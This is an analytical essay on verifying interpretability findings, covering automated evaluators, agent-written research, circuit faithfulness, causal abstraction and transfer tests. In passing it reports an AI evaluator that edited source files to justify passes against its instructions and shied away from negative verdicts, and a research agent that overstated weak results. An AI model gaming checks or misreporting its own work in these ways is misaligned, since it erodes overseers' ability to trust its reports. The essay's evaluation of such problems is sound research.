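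Running the original code again would presumably have given 0.66, because the code did compute the correlation on those 20 examples. MechEvalAgent found the problem only because it reconstructed the experiment from its description. In the notation of the previous section, the two numbers are values of Q for different sets of inputs. The higher value is, if anything, evidence in favour of the circuit. But both sets of inputs come from the same acronym dataset, so neither number shows whether the circuit works on other kinds of text.

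The research agent reasoned badly in the IOI replication. It concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the full model's logit difference, compared with 87% for Wang and colleagues' circuit. A negative value means that the circuit, run on its own, slightly favoured the wrong name on average. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent may have relied on its memory of the published work.

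No one needed to re-run anything to find this error, because the −4.2% figure was in the project's own records. The human judge also marked the conclusion as insufficiently justified, though without citing the number. Reproducing −4.2% exactly would have confirmed the measurement without correcting the false conclusion.

### Why 93.3% and 10% are not comparable

The headline figures do not support the conclusion that interpretability code is poor but the findings mostly generalise, because the checklists set very different standards for a pass. A project can fail on reproducibility because of one faulty or redundant block of code in one of three runs, whereas to pass on generalisability, each run needs only one favourable example per item.

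The generalisability items test a much weaker claim than any of the scope claims in the previous section: only that the finding holds at some new setting. Suppose a finding holds for only half of new inputs, and an agent tries three of them. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

The chance of passing all three runs is then 0.875³, or about 67%, so a finding that fails half the time would usually pass.

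In tests on new models, MechEvalAgent sometimes checked only whether the new model's early layers had the same general function, because the models differed in size. The human experts considered this insufficient. Bai and colleagues warn that a pass does not guarantee that a result transfers to other models.

The distribution of the failures is also suspicious. All three projects that failed were human-written, and Bai and colleagues suggest that this is partly because such repositories often contain code tailored to one architecture. If so, some of these projects may have failed because their code was hard to move to another model, not because the finding was false there. None of the 20 agent-written projects failed, not even the IOI replication, whose circuit did not work in its original setting.

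The 10% figure shows at most that, for 27 of the 30 projects, MechEvalAgent found at least one favourable example for each item that applied. Requiring one such example is a reasonable first screen, because a finding that transfers to nothing should fail it. But the figure doesn't estimate how many findings hold over a useful range of models or inputs.

### How well the evaluator agrees with people

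Bai and colleagues tested the evaluator by having human experts complete the same checklists, which included reproducing the work and testing whether it generalises. They compared the experts' judgements with those of the full system and two restricted versions.

| What the evaluator could use | Coherence | Reproducibility | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including running code | 89.3% | 80.6% | 81.1% |
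| All files, but without running code | Not measured | 57.2% | 20.0% |
| The final report only | 84.7% | 26.4% | 24.4% |

Access to the code matters a great deal for assessing reproducibility but little for assessing coherence, which an evaluator can mostly judge from the report. This is good evidence that reviewers who read only the paper cannot verify its results.

The generalisability column is harder to interpret. An evaluator that could not run code failed 87% to 90% of projects on each item, apparently by default, whereas the human experts recorded only about three generalisability failures in all 30 projects. An evaluator that always answered "pass" would have agreed with the experts on nearly every item that applied.

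Agreement on specific failures is more informative and much lower. The humans and MechEvalAgent together recorded about seven generalisability failures. Only one appeared on both lists, while MechEvalAgent alone recorded four and the humans alone recorded two. For reproducibility failures, the overlap was about a third.

Across all three checklists, Bai and colleagues report that MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 failures that humans identified, missed the other 20, and found 51 that the humans had not. (Their breakdown by checklist doesn't quite match these totals, and implies about 68 extra failures from MechEvalAgent and 17 that only humans found.) Many of the extra failures are real and useful to know about, as the acronym case shows. Others depend on how one reads the checklist. For example, MechEvalAgent counted copied blocks of code as redundant and the humans generally did not, so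 the two agreed on that item in only 30% to 40% of projects.

Humans caught an error in an open-ended project on multilingual instructions. The research agent had reported a support value of +0.13 for one neuron as an average over the whole task, but the figure came from translation alone. Bai and colleagues say that the failures only humans found involve interpretation and scope.

Three of the authors did all the human evaluation for these comparisons, so the judges were few and had a stake in the results. Each project had only one human judge, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed. The same three people rated the quality of their own system's evaluations at 4.7 or more out of 5. They compared their judgements with only the first of the three automated runs.

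The evaluator's independence is also a concern. In early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues nearly solved the problem by restricting its access to the files and tightening the instructions, but they found that it still tended to avoid negative verdicts when a checklist item was ambiguous. The replication step also uses the same model in a fresh session, so the second attempt may repeat the first one's mistakes.

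Still, MechEvalAgent is faster than human judges, who took 2.2 hours per project on average and 3.35 hours for the human-written repositories. It usually took under 30 minutes for agent-written projects and about an hour for the others.

### When the researcher is also an AI

Checks like these will matter more as agents write more of the research. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents a similar auditor, ReAgent, which compares agent-written papers with their code, partly by reading the code and partly by running it. Such an auditor can establish that a paper's claims match its code, but not that they hold in other settings.

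A successful replication by an agent may be weak evidence if the agent can recall the answer from memory. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit without letting it run any experiments. The model listed specific heads by layer and number, along with their roles. The researchers then had agents analyse the circuit from experimental results mixed with shuffled values. Accuracy dropped substantially only when the shuffled share exceeded 70%. Memory alone can't explain that drop, so the agents evidently used the data, but memory may still have helped them at lower levels of noise.

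Disagreement with a published finding can be more useful than agreement. Earlier researchers had described one head in the IOI circuit of Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern, which raised the question of how widely the label applied. Haklay and colleagues, rather than the agent, decided to test the head more broadly, on 150 passages of ordinary text. They found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

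One way to avoid the memory problem is to use unpublished circuits. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 small transformers that researchers had derived from short programs, so their mechanisms were known. The best agents assigned the right general role to 79% of components and correctly described 83% of the circuits' tasks. The stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations. Most problems arose when they tested those hypotheses, because some test plans were incomplete and some code failed. With GPT-5.4, only 52% of attempts to run code finished without an error, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. So even running new experiments is not yet routine, though re-running existing code nearly is.

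Agents also misread results they measured correctly. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to find the sparse-autoencoder feature that best represents a given concept, from a dictionary of 131,072 features. The agents wrote their own test sentences, and Tan and colleagues scored the chosen features on separate texts. The best agent scored 65.8 overall, while expert-selected features scored 85.6. When looking for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 chose one that was more active on an English control sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese original (3.81). Several other agents chose features that looked promising on their own sentences but stayed inactive on ordinary Portuguese text in the separate set. Re-running the agents' tests would have confirmed their measurements without revealing either problem.

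Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report a clear case of reproducible work with an unsupported conclusion in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage per project, and asked the original authors to review the papers the agents wrote. The agents did all the engineering, ran hundreds of experiments, and supplied a script to reproduce every result. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

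One question was how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a tabular model. The agent tried a few signals from the model's internal values, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The negative results may all be correct, but they cover only the signals the agent tried.

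Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are publicly sceptical of rapid self-improvement in AI. A second run of the table question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems, which makes it less likely that one model or set of tools caused them.

The agent's automated reviewer raised nearly the same objection as Nguyen, that negative results for six hand-designed statistics do not establish that there is no advantage. So current models can sometimes recognise a claim that goes too far. But the objection appeared among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. It is also unclear how well the reviewer could tell good papers from bad ones. It did not recommend acceptance in any round, but both papers were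 bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

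## Keeping the model and task and changing the analysis

Re-running an experiment repeats the researchers' choices. A more demanding check keeps the model and task, changes only the analysis, and tests whether the finding still holds. In Q(model, inputs, intervention, measure), the model and inputs stay fixed while the intervention and measure vary. The procedure that selected the circuit may vary too. This form of generalisation verification takes relatively little work because it requires no new model.

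### How the ablation changes the score

In 2024, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders tested several published circuits in this way in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. They list six choices behind any such ablation:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or single neurons
- whether to ablate a whole component or only some of its connections
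- what to put in place of the original value
- at which token positions to do so
- whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

Of the seven earlier studies they compared, no two made the same six choices.

The IOI circuit's score of 87% depends heavily on these choices. Wang and colleagues specified connections between heads, but they scored the circuit by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. This is worrying because they consider that version closest to the original hypothesis. Scores were lower when they took replacement values from single prompts instead of averages, and lower again when they ablated at every token position. Including more prompts in the reference average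 raised the score.

The result also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. One could instead compute a percentage for each prompt and average the percentages. As an invented example, suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The first method gives about 98%, and the second gives about 538%.

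(3 + 1) / (4 + 0.1) = 98%

(3/4 + 1/0.1) / 2 = (75% + 1,000%) / 2 = 538%

The second prompt dominates the second figure because the model's outputs for the two names are nearly equal there, so its score comes from dividing by a number close to zero. On the real IOI prompts, Miller and colleagues found individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

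Later work makes this problem look less serious. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so that averaging over prompts could not cause a mismatch. The scores still varied widely. For one prompt about subject-verb agreement, the distance from perfect faithfulness, |1 − f|, was 0.27 with 31 connections and about 80 with a larger circuit. The extreme values mostly came from prompts to which the full model hardly reacted. The difference between the circuit's output and the model's, without any division, tended to be smaller on those prompts. So a very large percentage usually results from dividing by a very small number, not from a broken circuit.

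The type of ablation also affects the result, and dividing by small numbers doesn't explain that effect. Miller and colleagues illustrate it with a very small transformer whose weights were compiled from a known algorithm. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the position of each token. Position information is the same for every prompt, so replacing the connection's value with its value on another prompt changes nothing, and by that test the connection isn't part of the circuit. But setting the value to zero destroys the position information, so by that test it is.

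Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer and reported that three automatic search methods failed to recover it fully. But those methods used a different kind of ablation, which swaps values between prompts. When Miller and colleagues compared the methods' results with the circuit that this ablation requires, all three had recovered that circuit perfectly.

Some disagreements between analyses are harmless because the analyses answer different questions. For IOI, zero ablation tests for everything the model needs to answer, including what it uses to decide that a name should come next. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves that decision intact and tests only how the model picks the name. Researchers should state which question their finding answers. Different questions don't explain disagreements caused by the order of averaging and dividing, because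 that order has nothing to do with the model.

### How the settings change the circuit

Miller and colleagues mostly took a circuit as given and varied the test. But the circuit usually comes from an automated analysis that has its own settings. Patching connections one at a time is slow, so researchers often use edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate how much each patch would change the output. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the original input and a corrupted one. Researchers then average each connection's score over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring connections.

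Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treated the resulting circuit as an estimate and asked how much it varies. They studied GPT-2 Small and two versions of Meta's newer Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, subject-verb agreement, and Greater-Than, a task in which the model must continue a sentence with a later year than the one mentioned. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

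First they drew 100 new datasets from the original by sampling its prompts with replacement (bootstrapping), and repeated the whole search on each. The average overlap was 0.56, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their connections. The researchers tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8, or about 89% of connections shared, for calling a circuit stable.

Part of the cause is that a connection's importance differs between prompts. In GPT-2 Small, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard computed the effects exactly, without the gradient shortcut, and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP it often exceeded the mean. An average over many prompts can still be reliable despite this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, 1,000 prompts give a standard error of 1/√1,000, or about 3%, of the mean. But a circuit is chosen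 by ranking the averages and applying a cut-off, so when many connections have similar scores, a small error can move one in or out of the circuit.

They then kept the data fixed and changed the settings. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of EAP-IG gave a Greater-Than circuit of 28 connections. Another version, which combined the scores by their median instead of their sum and used a different replacement value, gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, a Jaccard index of 0.086. The difference in size explains some of this, since the index would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. Yet both circuits performed about equally well, disagreeing with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts.

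The IOI results from the same model are less informative. Few researchers would accept any of the circuits as an explanation, because they all had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. However, two settings selected exactly the same six connections but gave error rates of 69% and 82%, presumably because they also used different ablations to test the circuit.

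A better estimator can remove some of the instability. Wu and colleagues point out that EAP-IG multiplies the total change in a connection's value by the average gradient, even though the value may change mostly in steps where the gradient is high. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step and sums the products. In the following invented example, two connections change over two steps.

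| | Values | Gradients | True effect on output | EAP-IG score | CEAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection 1 | 0, 9, 10 | 1, then 0 | 9 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 9 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 9 |
| Connection 2 | 0, 3, 6 | 1, then 1 | 6 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6 |

EAP-IG ranks the connections in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP's underlying score always ranks such additive contributions correctly. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as EAP-IG's or more across new samples from the same distribution, with similar faithfulness. But CEAP did not remove the differences between circuits for different sentence templates, which concern the inputs rather than the analysis.

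Instability can come from noise that better methods or more data would reduce, or from several circuits satisfying the criteria. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard say that their measurements are consistent with the second explanation but do not prove it.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

One way to separate the two is to use networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate, which eliminates search error. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks that compute simple logical functions. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

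They tested two strategies that together cover most mechanistic work. In "where-then-what", a researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets its parts. The IOI study largely followed this order. In "what-then-where", the researcher proposes an algorithm and then looks for its variables among the network's internal values.

For where-then-what, they deleted parts of the XOR network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. Then they tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. One neuron can have several readings. In an invented example, a neuron's value is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only B is 1, 0.6 when only A is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. If values above 0.3 count as "on", the neuron computes A OR B. With a threshold of 0.55 it copies A, and with 0.8 it computes A AND B. A neuron's reading counted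 as valid if it was consistent with the readings of the neurons feeding into that neuron. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total across all the circuits.

For what-then-where, they tested two of the many ways to compute XOR:

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, so the analysis did not identify a unique algorithm. It did not identify a unique location either, because there were 159 ways to assign the algorithms' intermediate values to neurons so that the network responded to interventions exactly as predicted.

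When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what, and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one assignment of an algorithm's variables.

The raw counts probably exaggerate the number of interestingly different explanations. They can count the same circuit twice, with and without an unimportant connection. And the neuron in the example above might be best described as a graded count of the inputs, which all three gates roughly approximate. But the two XOR formulas are different procedures by any ordinary standard, and both passed a strict causal test.

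It is less clear what this means for large models. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations for each function fell as they added functions, up to about four. A language model uses the same components for a huge number of tasks, so it may have fewer alternative explanations for each. But a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Preferring the simplest circuit didn't narrow the choice to one either. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should explain why. That is reasonable, although nobody can carry out the same count in a language model.

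### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

The causal test for what-then-where comes from causal abstraction, a theory that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed into a framework for interpretability. In this framework, saying that a network implements an algorithm means that an intervention on the algorithm has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network.

The usual test is the interchange intervention. For example, a network might receive four items and decide whether "item 1 equals item 2" and "item 3 equals item 4" are both true or both false. One hypothesis is that it first computes the truth value of each statement, L for the first and R for the second, and then compares L with R. The test has four steps.

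1. Choose a base input, such as one where both pairs are equal. L and R are both true, so the answer is "yes".
2. Choose a source input where items 1 and 2 differ, so that L is false.
3. In the algorithm, run the base input but replace L with its value from the source. L is now false and R is still true, so the answer becomes "no".
4. In the network, run the base input but replace the internal values that supposedly hold L with their values from the source. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also answer "no".

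Repeating this over many pairs of inputs gives the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of cases in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Unlike a probe, this tests whether the network uses the values as hypothesised.

Step 4 requires a decision about where L is. It might occupy particular neurons, but it could also be spread over a whole layer. Researchers therefore apply an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, to the layer's values h. They choose φ so that some coordinates of φ(h) correspond to L. The intervention becomes

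h(new) = φ⁻¹(L-coordinates of φ(h(source)), other coordinates of φ(h(base)))

Distributed alignment search learns φ from examples by adjusting it until the network's answers match the algorithm's. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains, the network and the algorithm stay fixed and only the alignment changes. The alignment φ is usually an orthogonal matrix, essentially a rotation of the coordinate axes. This choice reflects the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network stores each concept along certain directions.

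### Alignment maps that fit almost anything

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without some restriction on φ, a perfect alignment map exists for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, so passing the test is uninformative. The proof's most important assumptions are that every layer preserves enough information to tell all inputs apart, and that for every possible answer, each layer has some setting of its values that produces it. There must also be enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

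Roughly, if a layer's values identify the input, then a sufficiently complicated φ can recover the input, compute L from it, and write the result into the L-coordinates. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can compute the algorithm's new answer and set internal values that make the network give that answer. The alignment map is then running the algorithm, whether or not the network does.

The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps and tested them on held-out examples. For IOI, they used an algorithm with one internal variable, which records the order in which the two names appear in the sentence. They aligned it with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The maps reached 100% IIA even on models with random weights. They also fitted, less accurately, the trained versions of the two smallest models, which cannot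 do the task. These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

The choice of map also changed a finding about a trained network. On the task with four items, linear maps located L and R well in the first two layers but much less well in the third, as in earlier work. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers vanished. A researcher using only linear maps might therefore conclude that the information becomes harder to access deeper in the network.

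In practice, however, Sutter and colleagues could not fit every algorithm they tried. On the four-item task, one of their three algorithms stayed near 50% IIA under every map. That algorithm copies the first item and then computes the answer. They suspect that their non-linear map was still too small for it.

### Restricting the map

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. These maps approached perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and during training their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's ability, as one would expect if they detected something real. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody has found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, though some variables need several directions at once. However, researchers have found clearly non-linear representations in small recurrent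 networks that repeat sequences of symbols.

This is decent evidence for linear maps as a default. But the absence of known counterexamples is weaker evidence if most researchers search with linear tools. Sutter and colleagues say they find the linear hypothesis intuitively attractive but cannot justify it formally. They also observed that even a linear map sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map itself had learned part of the answer.

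Another option is to penalise complexity, so that a simple map with 90% IIA might count for more than a complicated one with 100%. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, where a powerful classifier can also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. They proposed several ways to weigh accuracy against complexity but never agreed on one.

The most convincing reply, in my view of the evidence, would need no assumption about linearity at all.

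One check is to test the alignment map on new inputs. In a further IOI experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained the map on sentences with one set of names and found that IIA was low on sentences with different names. The map had evidently learned something about the particular names rather than a general representation of their order. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should play a central part in causal abstraction. A transfer test can reject maps that fit only because they are flexible, though passing it doesn't prove that a map is the right one.

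### Random networks as a control

The randomly initialised Pythia models serve as a control. If an analysis finds the same structure in an untrained network, finding it in the trained network is not evidence of a learned mechanism.

Researchers often score a description of a sparse autoencoder feature by how well it predicts the texts on which the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores do not distinguish trained transformers from ones with random weights. Features in trained models may still be meaningful. But even an untrained network gives different words different internal values, so a feature that responds to one word can exist without any learning. A good score therefore shows only that the description fits the feature, and a claim that the model learned the feature needs other evidence.

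Random controls are easy to run and guard against mistaking the power of the tool for structure in the model. Passing one is only weak evidence that a finding generalises, because a linear map that works on the trained model and fails on the random one may still depend on the choice of prompts, layer or ablation.

### What a benchmark verifies

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, tests which analysis methods work best by running them on the same tasks and models and scoring them in the same way. One part compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for locating the variables of a proposed algorithm.

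A high score means that a method performs well on those tasks and models, by that measure. This is useful when choosing a method, and a finding from a method with a poor record deserves less trust. But the benchmark doesn't test whether a particular finding holds elsewhere. A method could find a more faithful IOI circuit than any competitor, and that circuit could still fail on sentences outside the benchmark. The ranking may also not carry over to a new task, and it depends on the choice of ablation. The three search methods that seemed to fail on the "x"-counting model achieved perfect recovery when the ablation was changed.

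### When several explanations matter

Having several explanations isn't always a problem. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, so a physicist can use whichever is more convenient. Interpretability researchers who accept practical success as enough evidence take a similar view.

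Even on that view, the predictions have to hold where someone wants to use them, and explanations of networks often agree only where researchers have tested them. The two Greater-Than circuits in Llama were about equally accurate, but a developer who wanted to disable the behaviour would cut 28 connections using one circuit and 10 using the other, with three in common. The circuits' similar error rates don't show which edit would work or what else it would damage.

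The IOI alignment maps are an even clearer case, because only sentences with new names revealed that the maps depended on particular names.

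## Keeping the model and changing the inputs

In a transfer test, researchers measure whether a finding from one kind of input holds on another, without refitting anything. One example is trying an alignment map on sentences with unfamiliar names. For a circuit, researchers choose the components and connections on one set of prompts, keep them fixed, and measure the circuit's faithfulness on prompts of a different kind. In Q(model, inputs, intervention, measure), only the inputs change.

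The new score means little alone, because a small circuit captures some kinds of prompt better than others. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, therefore compare it with the score of another circuit, which they find on the new prompts themselves. If f(i→j) is the faithfulness on prompts of type j of a circuit found on prompts of type i, then

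shortfall(i→j) = f(j→j) − f(i→j)

For example, if the circuit found on the new prompts scores 0.9 there and the imported circuit scores 0.6, the shortfall is 0.3.

A transfer test checks whether the explanation holds on new prompts, which is separate from whether the model performs well on them. The model may solve them using parts that the circuit leaves out, or fail in a way that the circuit reproduces faithfully.

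### Prompts that should break the IOI algorithm

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small on new kinds of prompt. Because the published algorithm discards repeated names, it should fail on prompts where both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues had already found that the full model makes more errors on such prompts, but they had not run the circuit on them.

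Nainani and colleagues wrote two prompt variants and generated 200 examples of each. DoubleIO prompts have "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so both names occur twice. TripleIO prompts also have "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary, the right answer, occurs three times and John twice.

| Prompts | Circuit's logit difference | Full model's logit difference | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
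| Ordinary IOI | 3.12 | 3.48 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2.72 | 2.12 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 3.17 | 1.23 | 2.586 |

The full model does worse on these prompts but still favours the right name. At the average logit difference, it makes "Mary" about 8 times as probable as "John" on DoubleIO prompts and 3.4 times as probable on TripleIO prompts. The circuit, run alone, makes "Mary" 15 and 24 times as probable, respectively. This is a failure of faithfulness, because the circuit favours "Mary" much more strongly than the model whose behaviour it should explain.

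Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the ablation and named it "S2 Hacking", after their label for the second occurrence of the subject (here the second "John"). In ordinary IOI prompts only John's name repeats, so the original search kept the paths from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition and left out the matching paths from other words. On a DoubleIO prompt, the full model receives one signal that John's name has occurred before and another that Mary's has. Mary's signal makes the prompt difficult, but researchers ablate the path that carries it when they run the circuit alone. Only John's signal remains, so the later heads always turn attention away from John, and the circuit outputs "Mary".

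The heads' attention supports this account. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary". One duplicate token head and two induction heads show a similar change. Two other S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why the full model still gets most of these prompts right. Ordinary IOI prompts could not have exposed the problem, however many were tested, because only one name repeats in them.

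To learn how the full model handles the variants, Nainani and colleagues searched for a new circuit on each, using the original path-patching method. They found the same heads in the same roles, and no other head had a large enough effect to be included. The DoubleIO circuit has the original 26 heads and 110 connections, plus 10 more connections that carry information from the second "Mary". The TripleIO circuit has another 10 for the third "Mary". With these additions, the circuits' logit differences are 77% and 79% of the full model's.

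This is good evidence that the heads have the same functions when a short sentence or two is added. Whether the finding generalises depends on its wording, because the list of 26 heads still holds but the fixed set of connections doesn't. The algorithm also needs another rule, because it doesn't specify what to do with two repeated names. The researchers found part of the missing rule in a previous token head that attends mostly to whichever name comes first in the prompt. The model does better when that name is the right answer. The researchers leave the rest of the mechanism to future work, and the new circuits still miss more than a fifth of the logit difference.

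### Transfer between 136 pairs of prompt types

Rai and colleagues ran the transfer test on a much larger scale, with GPT-2 Small and two newer models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used four tasks:

- **IOI**, including versions with three people, a passive verb, an extra sentence, or "Person X" and "Person Y" in place of names.
- **Entity binding**, in which the model reads where several objects are and completes a sentence such as "Box K contains the". The versions differ in the number of objects, their position in the list, the punctuation and the labels on the boxes.
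- **Addition**, with two or three numbers, in symbols or in a worded question.
- **Sequence completion**, in which the model continues a repeating list of names. In the harder versions it must match two or three preceding names, instead of one, to tell which name comes next.

For each of the 32 versions, the researchers used EAP-IG, the gradient method from the previous section, to find a circuit on 600 prompts, and kept the top 5% of connections. They then measured transfer between versions that differ in one respect, using 200 separate test prompts per version. They excluded tasks that a model could not do reliably, so the results for GPT-2 Small cover only IOI and sequence completion.

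A small shortfall may come from the choice of test prompts. To estimate that noise, Rai and colleagues drew two random resamples of a version's test set and measured how much the score of that version's own circuit differed between them. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the absolute difference as the noise floor. They counted a transfer as a failure if its shortfall exceeded the larger of the two versions' floors. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points.

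| Task | Pairs | Transfer in both directions | Transfer in one direction | Transfer in neither direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

If each direction is counted separately, 172 of 272 transfers (63%) succeeded. A researcher who found a circuit on one version and assumed it held on a closely related one would have been wrong more than a third of the time.

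One of the largest failures was in entity binding on Qwen. Rai and colleagues listed eight objects and asked about a different one in each version. The circuit found on questions about the last object scored 0.93 on those questions, but the circuit found on questions about the first object scored only 0.27 on them. (Their main text describes 0.93 as the first-object circuit's score on its own prompts, but their detailed results give 0.80.) Transfer in the other direction succeeded, with the last-object circuit scoring 1.22 on questions about the first object.

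Entity binding supplies three-quarters of the 136 pairs, and many pairs share a circuit, since eight positions in a list yield 28 pairs per model. The pairs are therefore far from independent, and the share that transfers would change with another choice of tasks. Sequence completion and entity binding already give opposite impressions of how often circuits transfer.

The noise floor is also too low for some purposes, because it measures only how much one circuit's score varies with the test prompts. It leaves out how much the circuit would change if the researchers had found it on 600 other prompts. Circuits from two halves of the same version had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.58, close to the 0.56 that Méloux and colleagues measured when they resampled prompts. Some of the seven pairs that failed in both directions are borderline. One had a shortfall of 5.9 points in one direction, against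 a floor of 5.3, and another had 6.4 against 4.7.

Replacing names with letters is a firmer case, because the circuits failed to transfer in either direction on all three models. On GPT-2 Small, the circuit found on names scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the circuit found on letters. On names, the letter circuit scored 0.60 and the name circuit scored 0.73. But this version also repeats the word "Person" several times and puts it directly before the answer, so the circuits may differ because of the new sentence pattern as well as the letters.

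Rai and colleagues interpret failed transfer in both directions as evidence of mechanistic diversity, where the model handles different examples of one task by different mechanisms. This is plausible given a paper they cite, in which Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding where earlier researchers had described one circuit. But failed transfer alone doesn't establish mechanistic diversity. Rai and colleagues point out that a drop may reflect a harder version of the task instead of a new mechanism. Two circuits can also differ when there is only one mechanism, as in the fully enumerated XOR network, which had 85 valid circuits.

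Comparing two circuits' connections cannot replace the transfer test, because overlap does not reliably show whether the circuits will transfer. The median Jaccard overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one, and 0.45 for pairs that failed in both. In Llama, the circuits for "10 + 50 =" and for a worded addition question overlapped by only 0.35, yet each circuit, when tested on the other version of the question, scored within 0.03 of that version's own circuit. The IOI circuits for names and letters overlapped about as much (0.30 to 0.39) but failed to transfer.

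### Why the IOI studies seem to disagree

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the IOI circuit generalises surprisingly well, while Rai and colleagues count IOI among their clearest examples of mechanistic diversity. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team held fixed. Nainani and colleagues searched for a circuit again on each variant and compared the lists of heads, while Rai and colleagues froze a set of connections and measured its faithfulness. In the DoubleIO results, the same 26 heads score 1.285 with 110 connections and 0.765 with 120, so circuits with identical heads can differ widely in faithfulness.

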